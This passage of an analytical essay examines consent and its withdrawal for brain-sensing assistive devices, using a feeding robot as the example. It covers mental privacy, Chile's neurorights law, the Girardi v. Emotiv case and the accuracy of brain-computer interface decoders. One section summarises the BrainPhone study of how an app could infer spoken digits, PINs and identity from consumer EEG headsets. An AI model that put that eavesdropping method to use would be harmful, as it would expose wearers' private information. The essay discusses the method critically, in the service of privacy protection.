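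This helps people who panic but does little for those who freeze. Sun lowers the standard for the state of mind in which a person can object, but the woman in the example still objects out loud. One could also lower the standard for what counts as an act and accept a groan, a half-raised hand or a slight turn of the head, which would cover many more people. But a view that counts only deliberate acts could not accept a raised pulse, because that is not an act.

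The remaining reply is that people have a duty to ask. Dougherty, in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, cites Yale University's policy, which requires clear agreement throughout a sexual encounter and does not count the absence of a "no" as agreement. Somebody who freezes is no longer expressing agreement, so under this policy their partner has to stop. The blog post *Why communication is needed for consent* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) explains that such rules enforce what the performative theory already requires, whereas on the attitudinal theory they are an extra precaution.

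This reply protects a person who freezes better than the other two, because doing nothing no longer counts as agreeing. It suits encounters in which both people can easily keep showing that they want to continue, but not a meal, where every bite would need approval. In Bolinger's less demanding version, people should seek better evidence when a mistake would be serious and would mainly harm the other person, especially if they could easily ask. Neither version is enough for someone who cannot answer or is too afraid to answer honestly.

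### Pausing before the act comes

Both theories give the robot a reason to pause when the diner's head turns and their pulse rises. On the attitudinal theory, these signs may be evidence that the permission has already ended. On the performative theory, the permission still stands, but the diner may be about to withdraw it or may be unable to. Feeding someone against their will is serious enough to justify a brief pause to check, if the robot can do so safely.

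The diner could also decide before the meal how the robot should respond to its sensors. Dougherty points out in *Fickle consent* that people can attach conditions to their consent. A diner could agree to the meal on condition that the robot pauses whenever its sensors suggest an objection, and waits for a deliberate signal before continuing. By pausing, the robot would be following an instruction the diner gave on purpose, although the pulse itself would still not be a message.

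## The case for a right to mental privacy, and how Chile made it law

For a feeding robot to pause when the diner's pulse rises or their EEG shows an error-related potential, the diner has to wear sensors that record these signals throughout the meal. People who defend a right to mental privacy regard this recording as something done to the diner, and they hold that permission to feed someone does not include permission to record their brain.

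### Recording as an act that needs permission

Calls for special rights over the brain and mind, known as neurorights, took shape in two papers from 2017. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right to mental privacy in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. Mental privacy is a person's control over access to information about their mental states. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, by a group led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering, called for international agreements to protect neurorights. These agreements would also define which uses of neurotechnology and AI are forbidden, much as the convention on enforced disappearances lists prohibited acts.

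Chilean senators later adopted the group's proposals. Their motion, which appears in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), lists five rights: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will and self-determination, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. Mental privacy is the most relevant of these to a machine designed to detect when a person changes their mind.

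The argument for a right to mental privacy starts from the ordinary rules of consent. A caregiver who notices a diner turning away sees only what anyone at the table could see, but an EEG headset records signals that are invisible to others and that the diner cannot hide. People normally control what others know about them by keeping a straight face or changing the subject, which they cannot do with their EEG. They can control only whether anyone records it and what happens to the recording, so both should require their permission.

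Sun and colleagues connect brain-computer interfaces to two older accounts of privacy. Alan Westin held in 1967 that people should decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting it came from. On her account, a care home that records a diner's EEG so that a fork can be stopped when they object should not then search the recording for signs of depression. Sun and colleagues propose a similar limit, which they call task necessity. A stop detector has to detect whether the diner objects, which doesn't require identifying the diner or measuring how tired they are.

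None of this makes recording wrong in itself, since the diner can agree to wear the headset, just as they agreed to be fed. The difficulty is that they can also change their mind about wearing it.

### The consent regress

Suppose the diner has agreed to breakfast and to an EEG recording that will show whether the meal becomes unwelcome. Ten minutes in, they still want breakfast but no longer want their brain recorded. How would the system find out?

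The system could wait for a deliberate signal to stop recording, but it would then apply a stricter standard to ending the recording than to ending the meal, which it stops on unspoken signals. If it looked for unspoken signs that the recording had become unwelcome, it would have to keep recording to find them. A second monitor, set up to check on the first, would need its own permission, which could also end, so a third would have to check on the second, and so on. Using one recording for both purposes avoids this series but is circular, because the system could learn that the diner no longer wanted to be recorded only by analysing signals it had recorded after the permission ended.

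If detection were quick and reliable, the unwanted recording might last only a few seconds, which most people would probably tolerate. But an objection to being recorded is probably harder to detect than an objection to a bite. An error-related potential follows an event, such as a robot arm moving the wrong way, and a headset that records silently gives the diner no such event to react to. If the decoder missed the objection, the recording would continue until the end of the meal.

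Whether the regress arises depends partly on what consent is. If consent is an act, as the performative theory holds, permission to record lasts until the diner takes the headset off or asks someone to remove it, and there is no regress. The attitudinal theory holds that consent is a state of mind, so permission ends as soon as the diner's mind changes, and any recording after that wrongs them. The regress is therefore most awkward for people who want machines to act on unspoken signals because they hold the attitudinal theory.

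An off switch solves the problem for anyone who can use it, which is why Sankaran and colleagues wanted users of speech implants to have one. But a diner who can switch off the recording can probably also stop the fork with the same signal, so the sensors would mainly save time. People who cannot produce any deliberate signal could benefit most from the sensors but would be unable to switch them off.

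For them, permission to record could expire after each meal. This would limit how long an unwanted recording lasted, but someone would then have to renew the permission on their behalf. A diner who can communicate now but expects to lose that ability could instead agree in advance to be recorded throughout each meal, even if they change their mind during it. They could not withdraw that consent for the half hour the meal lasts, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for monitoring them. This arrangement is easier to defend if an unwanted recording does much less harm than an unwanted bite, which depends on what the recording could reveal.

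### What a consumer headset can reveal

*BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, 2026) tested what an ordinary app could learn from a headset sold for games, meditation or work. On a phone, an app has to ask before it uses the microphone, and an indicator shows when the microphone is on. EEG headsets have neither safeguard. The wearer agrees once, when pairing the headset, and apps can then receive the raw signal without asking again. Audits of app stores for these devices found no restrictions on what an app could do with the signal.

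Twenty people sat still, wearing an Emotiv Epoc X headset with 14 electrodes. Each read aloud 100 digits from a screen and listened to 1,000 recorded digits in ten voices. The researchers recorded no sound. They divided the signal from each electrode into five frequency bands and trained a classifier to name the digit from the strength of each band at a given instant. Using only four electrodes on the left front of the head, it named spoken digits correctly 87.85% of the time and heard digits 86.20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With a single electrode on the forehead, it named spoken digits correctly 72.24% of the time. Signals from the same four electrodes identified which of the 20 people was speaking 90.89% of the time.

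These figures are probably too high. The headset takes 128 samples a second, and the researchers separately scored each of the 119 samples from every spoken digit. They pooled the samples from all the digits before setting a fifth aside for testing, so the classifier could have trained on most of an utterance and been tested on the rest. Neighbouring samples are very similar, so it may have learned to recognise particular utterances instead of digits in general. The team's estimate that an attacker would recover a whole four-digit PIN 60% of the time treats the score for single samples as the score for whole digits, and assumes that errors are independent. All of a person's recordings also came from one day, so the identity result doesn't show that an app would recognise them after they took the headset off and put it on again a week later.

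In a stricter test, the researchers trained their speech detector on the first half of each person's session and ran it on the second half. It found 77.2% of the utterances, and 69.5% of its detections were correct, with 5.6 false alarms a minute. An app without access to the microphone could therefore tell roughly when the wearer was talking. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signal probably came from the muscles of the face and jaw, but an eavesdropper could still use it.

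The attack also needs a labelled recording from the wearer, which an app could obtain by presenting it as part of the set-up. A stop detector would also need continuous access to the signal and a set-up recording, with labels marking objections instead of digits. Anyone who installed one would have to trust its developer not to look for anything else in the signal.

### Keeping only the stop command

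An engineer could reply that the EEG never has to leave the headset. A processor on the device could estimate whether the diner objects, send "stop" if so, and immediately overwrite the recording. Mandal and colleagues similarly recommend that operating systems give apps only derived signals, such as a level of focus or a command, and put raw EEG behind a separate permission with a visible indicator. They have not yet tested this defence.

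Sending only one yes-or-no answer a second would greatly reduce what could leak. The Epoc X produces about 13 megabytes an hour, or 6.5 megabytes during a half-hour meal. The answers for the same meal would total 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. If the device's software worked as claimed, nobody could use them to work out which numbers the diner had heard on the phone.

The detector would still have to learn from recordings of the diner, and somebody would have to keep them at least until the training was finished. If the diner's brain signals changed as an illness progressed, the detector would need new recordings. The trained model could also leak private information. Sun and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data, or infer sensitive facts about the people in it, from a model's parameters or confidence scores. A device that sent only "stop", without a probability,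 would at least keep the confidence scores private.

Even a list of stop commands can reveal private feelings. If the robot halted whenever a particular relative sat down, the list could show that the diner was uneasy around that person, even if the diner wanted to keep that private.

Deleting the recordings would also make mistakes harder to investigate. A diner who had been fed against their will could not show that the detector had missed the signs, and an engineer could not find out why. As a compromise, the device could keep the last minute or so in encrypted form and release it only with the diner's agreement, but that would not help someone who cannot communicate.

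Whether local processing satisfies the argument for mental privacy depends on what the right protects. If it protects people's control over what others know, a device that reveals only "stop" intrudes very little. If it protects the brain from any analysis without permission, the device still intrudes, because it analyses everything it records. Either way, the diner has to agree to wear it, so the regress remains. But an unwanted recording that disappears within seconds does much less harm than one a company stores, which makes it more reasonable for the diner to agree in advance to being monitored for the whole meal.

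### Chile's constitutional amendment

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Yuste had met the senator Guido Girardi in January 2019 to discuss an amendment, according to *Neurorights in Chile* by the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste founded and chairs. Girardi and four other senators introduced the amendment on 7 October 2020.

The amendment met almost no opposition. Of the 43 senators in office, 37 voted for the general proposal and 39 for its text. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri report in *Neuroderechos en Chile* (2026) that the vote in the Chamber of Deputies was 143 to none, with one abstention. They see the near-unanimity as a sign that legislators never seriously debated whether the country needed the change. The amendment became Law 21.383 on 25 October 2021.

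The law added a paragraph to article 19, number 1, which already protected life and physical and psychic integrity. The new paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their integrity. Ordinary law sets the conditions for using technology on people, but it must specially protect "brain activity" and "the information derived from it", as Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* translates the text.

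The constitutional paragraph doesn't name any of Yuste's five rights. Belisario and colleagues explain that legislators had trouble defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts" and settled for more general wording. The paragraph doesn't mention consent or its withdrawal either. A Chilean diner who objected to the headset could appeal to the constitution's protection of brain activity, but would have to look elsewhere for rules on how to withdraw permission and what must happen next.

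### Girardi v. Emotiv

The first test of the amendment came from Girardi, one of the people who had proposed it. By then a former senator, he bought an Emotiv Insight online. The Insight has five electrodes and is simpler than the headset in the BrainPhone study, which Emotiv also made. He created an account, accepted the terms and installed the software. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his own brain recordings, while Emotiv stored them in its cloud.

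Girardi asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data and change its privacy policy, and to ban sales of the Insight in Chile until it did. He argued that stored brain data could be hacked, used for surveillance or sold without authorisation. Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented to the use of his personal data and brain data, and had not shown any actual harm. Users could revoke their consent to the use of brain data at any time. The company also kept data for scientific and historical purposes. It said it had anonymised and encrypted this data and stored it separately, so the data counted as statistics and privacy law no longer applied.

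Emotiv's defence shows that withdrawing consent might achieve little. It could stop further use of the data in a person's account, but it would not affect the copies the company had already separated from their name. Those copies are also hard to anonymise. Sun and colleagues note that patterns in brain signals can still identify a person after a company removes their name, and Mandal and colleagues cite EEG login systems that recognise people with 97–98% accuracy.

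On 9 August 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's physical and psychic integrity and his right to privacy by selling the device and storing his brain data. It ordered Emotiv to delete, without further procedure, everything it had stored from his use of the headset. The court also told the Instituto de Salud Pública, the public health authority, and the customs service to make sure that the device and its data complied with Chilean law.

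For research on neural data, the court relied on Law 20.120, which covers scientific research on human beings and requires detailed informed consent. Emotiv therefore needed more than a customer's acceptance of its product terms to use the data for research. Belisario and colleagues object that the court never explained how a law written for research participants applies to a company like Emotiv, or why it did not rely on the data protection law, which seemed closer to the facts.

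The ruling established that someone who had clicked "accept" could later have their recordings deleted, even without proof of harm. Girardi expressed his change of mind by going to court, and the ruling did not decide how a machine should recognise one.

### Information inferred from the brain

The health authority carried out the court's instruction in 2024 and concluded that the Insight was not a medical device. Stanford Law School explains that Chilean rules classify a product by its intended purpose. Emotiv sold the Insight for research and personal use and did not claim that it diagnosed or treated anything, so the headset fell outside the authority's ordinary powers.

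This leaves nobody clearly responsible for checking such products before they go on sale. A court can order a company to delete data after someone complains, but few buyers will sue over a headset, and many will never find out what the company has inferred about them.

The gap is widest for inferred information. Besides recording EEG, the Insight's software scores users' mental performance, detects facial expressions and recognises simple mental commands. The constitution covers information "derived from" brain activity, and a score calculated from EEG seems to qualify. But the ruling mainly concerned stored recordings, and it did not settle how the law should classify scores or profiles, which agency should supervise them, or what people could do if theirs were wrong.

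For a feeding robot, "this diner probably wants to stop" would be this kind of inference. A device that deleted the EEG and kept only the stop commands would avoid the problem the court dealt with, but Chilean law is unclear about the commands themselves. The diner might want to have them deleted, or to correct one that the decoder got wrong. Girardi's case gives some support for deletion but doesn't cover correction.

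### The implementing bill and the data protection law

Bill 13.828-19 would turn the constitutional principle into detailed rules. It would require strict, specific and explicit informed consent before anyone uses neurotechnology on a person. It would also amend Law 20.120 so that its consent rules clearly cover neuroscience and neurotechnology.

The Senate has passed the bill, but the Chamber of Deputies has not. Only the constitutional amendment is in force, though the Neurorights Foundation's timeline can give the impression that the bill is too, because it lists lawmakers approving a law on identity, free will and mental privacy in September 2021. Belisario and colleagues thought the bill was unlikely to move again because the president had not renewed its priority in Congress. However, the Chamber's committee on the future and science resumed work on it in April 2026. It heard presentations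 in the week of 6 April and scheduled a session for the following week with experts, including Yuste. The bill was still in committee at that stage.

A general data protection law could fill part of the gap sooner. Law 21.719, which creates a data protection agency, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The agency should have been working by 1 June. In August it still did not exist, and associations of large companies were asking for a delay (Marusic, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, 2026). The government proposed postponing the start without changing the law's main duties (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). In November, the Chamber approved a delay to 15 October 2027 (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026), which left the bill ready to become law (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección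 de Datos Personales*, 2026).

Until then, Law 19.628, from 1999, continues to apply. It lets people see, correct and delete their personal data and object to its use. These rights help someone who finds out that a company holds their brain data and can write to ask for its removal, but they were not designed for someone whose objection lasts a few seconds and who has no way of expressing it.

### Critics of the Chilean approach

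Belisario and colleagues think the amendment was unnecessary. The constitution already protected psychic integrity, privacy and personal data, and other laws required informed consent to treatment and research. In their view, a machine that could read thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy but would not require a new one, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They think the court could have ordered Emotiv to delete the data under ordinary data protection law.

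Supporters answer that rights have often developed in response to technology. The senators' motion cites the 1970s and 1980s, when computers made it easy to process personal records and German courts developed a right to control information about oneself. Stanford Law School accepts that ordinary law might have been enough for the deletion order, but says the amendment gives information derived from the brain its own constitutional status. The critics have the stronger case where a company stores a named person's recordings, because that person already has a right under the older law to have them deleted. The amendment could add more where a company has deleted the recordings and kept only its conclusions, but no court has yet tested this.

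Critics also complain that the terms are too vague. The court did not say whether brain activity counts as personal data or, if so, as sensitive data. The bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. Supporters could reply that the broad wording is deliberate, since nobody knows what future devices will infer, and that courts can interpret it case by case. This approach suits a constitution better than a bill that restricts medical treatment, because doctors need to know in advance what is allowed. Belisario and colleagues would prefer technical guidelines and small supervised trials of new rules, which regulators can revise as devices change.

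They also object to singling out the brain, because rights belong to a whole person. The same objection arises against neural-data laws in other countries. In the case of the feeding robot, one version might infer from EEG that the diner wants to stop, and another might infer it from their pulse and the angle of their head. Both would reveal the same wish, but Chile's special protection would most clearly cover only the first. Defenders of the law can say that people can partly control their faces and not their EEG, but this argument doesn't apply to the pulse, which people control little better than their brain waves.

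Belisario and colleagues criticise Girardi himself, describing the lawsuit as staged to win support for the bill. Girardi, a doctor and experienced politician, knew what he was agreeing to, and they think he went back on his own decision when he sued. But people can withdraw consent they gave knowingly, and even these critics think he had a right to deletion under the data protection law. Their point is stronger against his request to stop Emotiv selling the headset to anyone else in Chile.

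The most serious criticism, made by Belisario and colleagues drawing on earlier work by Ruiz, is that the bill would prohibit the use of brain-computer interfaces on patients who cannot consent. Some of these patients would lose their only chance of communicating, leaving them isolated and completely dependent on others. This would also affect the families and carers who want to talk to them. Requiring explicit consent beforehand could delay emergency treatment after a stroke or a severe injury. The critics cite an earlier Chilean law, Law 20.584, as evidence that overly strict rules can damage medical research.

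The senators do not seem to have wanted this, since their motion praises technologies that support people with motor disabilities. A defender of the strict rule could argue that patients who cannot object are the easiest to exploit, so a ban protects them from experiments they would have refused. But the rules for research on people who lack capacity address that danger less drastically, by requiring someone else's agreement and stopping if the person appears to object.

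A ban would also create a version of the regress at the start. For some patients, an interface may be the only way to give consent, so a law that required their consent before anyone fitted one would make it impossible to ask them. A more workable rule would allow a short trial with a relative's agreement and require it to stop at any sign of distress. Once the interface could reliably distinguish the patient's "yes" from their "no", the first question would be whether they wanted to keep using it.

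## How accurately a deliberate yes, no or stop can be decoded

An interface distinguishes "yes" from "no" most reliably when the user is trying to be understood, has electrodes in the brain and can still move a little. Accuracy usually falls when any of these conditions is missing.

### Attempted speech

The most accurate decoders work with people who try to speak aloud but can no longer be understood. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man in his forties with ALS and 256 electrodes in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. After 30 minutes of training on sentences he tried to say, the decoder got 99.6% of his words right from a vocabulary of 50. The next day, the researchers enlarged the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2% after another 1.4 hours of training data. With more data it reached 97.5%, and it was still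 at that level more than eight months after the operation. He is the man who later used his implant at home with 99% accuracy.

At 97.5% accuracy, one word in 40 is wrong, but this average does not show how often "stop" is decoded correctly. In these systems, a neural network estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting, and a language model then chooses the most likely words. The language model can correct many errors in a long sentence because the other words provide context, but a one-word command provides none. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, also warn that a language model's predictions can outweigh the evidence from the brain, so a fluent sentence does not prove that the decoder got a "not" right.

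Accuracy also changes over time. Vansteensel and colleagues report that signals from electrodes inside the brain vary over hours, days and weeks, so the decoder needs frequent recalibration. Yang and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Card and others, say that lasting communication depends on stable recordings and manageable calibration as well as on the decoder. Khajehnejad and colleagues want researchers to test speech interfaces for delay, uncertainty and unintended output too. These measures matter more for a stop command than for conversation, because a user may not have time to repeat a misread "stop".

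### Imagined speech

Attempting to speak is tiring for someone with severe paralysis, and it can produce distracting noises. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could imagine speaking instead. Their four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three could still make sounds, though strangers could not understand them, and the fourth could move only his eyes.

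The researchers first tested seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one woman with ALS, a simple classifier correctly identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Each word produced a similar pattern of brain activity in both cases, but the patterns for imagined words were weaker and, in her recordings, differed from one another only about half as much as those for attempted words.

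The three participants who could make sounds then imagined whole sentences that they had read on a screen, while a decoder transcribed them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54% in tests of 15 to 29 sentences. One of them was the man whose attempted speech had been decoded with an error rate of 2.5%. His attempted and imagined speech were tested on different days with different sentences, but decoding was clearly much less accurate when he imagined the sentences.

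All three still preferred imagining to attempting, because imagining took less effort and looked more natural. Imagining would also suit a diner who wanted to stop the robot with a mouth full of food. However, some of the man's accuracy came from a language model that rechecked each sentence after he finished it, which would be too late for an urgent "stop".

An interface that responds to imagined speech may also respond to private thoughts. Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid, without telling them to count in words. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the counting went on. In another test, the researchers asked them to think of something verbal, such as song lyrics or a film quotation. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words per trial for one participant and 9.3 for the other. When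 they tried to clear their minds, it still produced 5.8 and 4.6 words.

Most of this output was gibberish, and the researchers could not accurately decode complete sentences from free thought. The gibberish is still a problem for a stop command, because a decoder that produces words when the person has nothing to say could produce "stop".

### Telling an attempt from a thought

A diner may think "I wish this would stop" without wanting the robot to do anything. Kunz and colleagues found a signal that helps distinguish such silent thoughts from attempts to speak.

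They had to design the experiment carefully, because the average activity of brain cells drifts during a session. If a participant attempted words for ten minutes and then imagined them for ten minutes, drift alone could make the two look different. The researchers therefore mixed attempted and imagined words at random. They reduced the recording of each word to 128 numbers per group of electrodes, which can be treated as a point in a space with 128 dimensions. If a is the average point for attempted words and b the average point for imagined words, the direction from one to the other is

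v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

They called this the motor-intent dimension. To find out what it contributed, they subtracted the part of each recording x that lies along v, leaving x − (x · v)v. A classifier then identified the word about as well as before, but confused attempted speech with imagined speech much more often. The dimension therefore mainly carried information about whether the person was trying to speak, and little about the word itself.

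The man who could move only his eyes had this signal too, although his attempts to speak produced no visible movement. So an attempted "stop" might still be detectable in someone who is almost completely paralysed. His part of the study covered only single words, so it does not show how well he could have used a speech decoder.

The researchers also trained a decoder to ignore imagined speech by labelling recordings of attempted sentences with their speech sounds and recordings of imagined sentences as silence. It decoded attempted speech about as well as a standard decoder and produced almost no output during imagined speech. They tested it offline, on recordings of 30 sentences per participant, so nobody has yet shown that the method works while a person is using the interface and reacting to its output.

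Sankaran and colleagues wanted speech implants to ignore private inner speech but knew of no experiment that had isolated the intention to communicate. The motor-intent dimension only partly fills this gap, because it reflects the effort to speak rather than the wish to be heard. It could distinguish a "stop" that the diner tries to say from one they only imagine, but not an imagined "stop" meant as a command from one that they merely happen to think of.

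### An imagined keyword

Kunz and colleagues tried a password for people who want to communicate by imagining speech. The interface produced no text until it detected the imagined phrase "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because it is phonetically complex and people rarely say it.

One woman with ALS tested the system in real time. She imagined saying each of 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. A trial counted as correct if the system produced text after the keyword or no text without it. The system was correct in 79 of the 80 trials, an accuracy of 98.75% (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%).

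The researchers do not say whether the mistake was a missed keyword or a false detection. If it was a miss, sensitivity was 97.5% (39 out of 40) and specificity was 100%. If it was a false detection, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 97.5%. Both figures are also very uncertain because there were only 40 trials of each kind. Even if the system had detected all 40 keywords, its true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as about 91%.

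Once unlocked, the same system got 43.45% of the words wrong, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words. Detecting one distinctive phrase was therefore far easier than transcribing an ordinary sentence, which is encouraging for anyone designing a stop command. The diner's robot could treat the keyword as the order to stop, without transcribing anything.

The experiment was an easier test than a real meal would be. The woman used the keyword in half the trials, and the researchers built that rate into the language model, but a diner might want to stop the robot only once in several days. The same model might then detect the keyword too often, while one adjusted to the lower rate might miss it. The 40 sentences without the keyword also amounted to only minutes of imagined speech, too little to estimate how many false stops the system would produce over hours of eating, talking and daydreaming.

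A long, unusual phrase also takes time to imagine and may be hard to remember in a panic, so the faster detector of attempted grasps may be a better model for an emergency stop. The phrase suits less urgent decisions, such as ending the meal or confirming a "yes".

### Decoding without surgery

Non-invasive decoders are much less accurate, and some of their apparent progress did not come from decoding brain activity. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) examined an influential method for identifying the words a person hears. It uses EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The method takes three seconds of recording from the start of each word and analyses all the words of a sentence together.

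Because most words last much less than three seconds, neighbouring recordings overlap, and the size of the overlap reveals how long each word lasted. Duration alone helps to identify a word, since "the" is usually much shorter than "breakfast". The method named 22.3% of words correctly from real brain recordings and 22.0% when the researchers replaced them with artificial signals that had the same overlaps. When it analysed the real recording of each word separately, it named 9.5% correctly.

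Analysing words separately gave worse results for single words, but the predictions were based on brain signals and combined better with a language model. The new method had a word error rate of 65.6% on sentences chosen for their usefulness to patients. Averaging five responses to each word reduced this to 36.6%. The main tests used one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. The decoder chose from only 92 words and was given the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence. A diner who thinks "stop" provides none of this information and cannot be expected to repeat the thought five times. The tests also decoded words that the person heard, which is different from decoding words that someone means.

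A simple "yes" or "no" is easier to decode. Choi and Kim (2019), in *Covert Intention to Answer "Yes" or "No" Can Be Decoded*, recorded EEG from 23 healthy students who silently answered questions about themselves. The decoder was right 86% of the time on average, with individual students ranging from 69% to 98%. It used signals from the first 1.2 seconds after the word that settled the answer appeared, while the student worked out the answer and then held it in mind.

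However, the decoder may have detected people noticing a false fact rather than the answers themselves. A student would see "Is your job a student?" or "Is your job a teacher?", so the answer was "no" whenever the question contained a false fact. One of the most useful signals was a frontal brain rhythm that the researchers link to noticing errors. They also suggest that "no" may have been harder to hold in mind because the Korean word is longer. If a robot asked "Do you want another bite?", neither answer would involve a false fact, and the decoder might do much worse.

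The 86% is probably also a little too high, because the researchers used the same recordings to choose the most informative parts of the signal and to calculate the result. They recommend testing the method with questions about wishes and preferences, and with patients.

For now, a diner who wants to avoid surgery would do better with a detector of intended movement, although the earlier scalp systems missed many movements and often produced false detections. Asking a question before each bite would reduce false detections, because the decoder would need to run only after the question, but the diner could not use the decoder to interrupt.

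### When no movement is left

People in a completely locked-in state have lost all voluntary movement, including reliable control of their eyes. Vansteensel and colleagues cite a study in which about 18% of people with ALS who had used an invasive ventilator for more than five years had reached this state. Another 33% or so could communicate only minimally. These people have the most to gain from a brain-computer interface, but it has been hard to get evidence that one works for them.

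In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and others reported decoding yes-or-no answers from four completely locked-in patients with more than 70% accuracy. They used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Spüler (2019) reanalysed the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* and found an average accuracy of 49.4%, no better than chance. The decoder did not perform significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

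Spüler also found an error in the original statistics. The team had averaged the recordings over trials and sessions before testing whether "yes" and "no" produced different responses. This removed the variation between trials and left only the differences between sensors, which all measured much the same thing, so almost any gap between the averages looked significant. When Spüler shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels at random ten times, the team's method gave a significant difference every time.

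In September 2019, the German Research Foundation (DFG) found that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct several times. Its sanctions included a ban on applying for grants (DFG, *Scientific Misconduct*, 2019). Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* lists problems that a University of Tübingen commission identified, including selective use of data, missing data and undisclosed analysis scripts. Birbaumer told reporters that he stood by the studies (Scientific American). PLOS Biology retracted the paper that December (*Retraction*, 2019). A legal settlement later left the DFG's decision largely intact (DFG, 2022).

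Spüler points out that another team's claim to have communicated with completely locked-in patients using EEG rested on ten trials. Random guessing gets at least eight of ten yes-or-no answers right about once in every 18 such tests, so a good score on a test this short can easily be luck.

Some evidence suggests that communication can survive the loss of all movement. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months. They controlled an interface by attending to flickering lights, with a median accuracy of 83.3%. One kept using it to answer yes-or-no questions after becoming completely locked in. The method requires working eyesight, which people with ALS can also lose.

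*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS for whom an implant was the last resort. He agreed to the operation through eye movements while he still could. Two relatives then gave written permission, and a family judge approved it after visiting him.

At first, the researchers found no consistent response in the implant's recordings when they asked the man to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue and foot. An agreed signal such as clenching the right hand would therefore have failed for him, although it suits many people with some remaining movement. After almost three months, the researchers played him a tone whose pitch followed the activity of a few brain cells. He learned to raise the pitch for "yes" and lower it for "no", and used these answers to choose letters as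 a computer voice read them out.

In practice sessions before he began spelling, the participant matched the target tone in 86.6% of 5,700 trials. Asking him a question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 95% if his errors were independent, but they probably clustered on bad days. His accuracy was below 80% in 17.1% of the final practice sessions before spelling, and in the worst it was 50%, which is chance level.

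The study covered 135 days of sessions. On 28 days, the participant controlled the tone too poorly for the researchers to attempt spelling. On another 63, he tried to spell but produced nothing intelligible. On the remaining 44, about one day in three, he wrote intelligible messages at an average of roughly one letter a minute.

The number of good days depends partly on the judgement of three of the researchers, who decided which messages were intelligible. But requests for goulash soup, a head massage from his mother and an album by the band Tool are very unlikely to have arisen by chance, so they are stronger evidence of communication than a score on yes-or-no questions could be.

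His good days show that someone with no reliable movement can tell others what they want. But on two days out of three, he could not have used the system to spell out an objection, so silence from an interface cannot count as permission. The system was also unavailable between sessions, because the researchers had to adjust it by hand, often several times a day. On day 461 after the operation, he asked them, "why cant you leave the system on".

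### Patients who seem unresponsive

After a severe brain injury, doctors may not know whether a patient is aware. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) tested 353 adults at six centres. Researchers asked patients to perform mental tasks, such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while recording their brain activity with EEG or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen.

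Sixty of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands at the bedside, or one in four, responded in the brain tests. *Can she hear me?* (2026) cites up to one in four for patients diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but showing no sign of awareness. However, more than half of the 60 had shown some awareness, for example by following an object with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply a figure closer to one in five for patients in a coma or vegetative state.

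The results for the other 112 patients are more important for interpreting silence. All of them could visibly follow commands or otherwise communicate at the bedside, but only 43 (38%) passed a brain test.

The fMRI and EEG tests could miss real responses for several reasons. Patients had to keep up a mental task for minutes, which takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. Their alertness also varied during the day. The centres set strict criteria so that random brain activity would seldom count as a response, but this also meant missing real ones. Even among healthy volunteers, response rates in earlier tests ranged from 70% to 100%, depending on the method. The fMRI and EEG results also agreed with each other little more often than expected by chance.

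A negative result should therefore only slightly lower a doctor's estimate of the chance that a silent patient can follow commands. Suppose that estimate starts at 50% and the test never gives a false positive. If the test misses 62% of patients who can follow commands, as it did among the visibly responsive patients, the chance is still nearly 40% after a negative result. The miss rate may differ for silent patients, since their injuries are different, but it would be a mistake to treat a negative result as proof that a patient is not conscious and cannot object.

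Bedside examinations also miss some conscious patients. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* notes that non-expert teams may diagnose up to 40% of minimally conscious patients as vegetative. Repeating both kinds of test on different days gives a patient more chances to respond.

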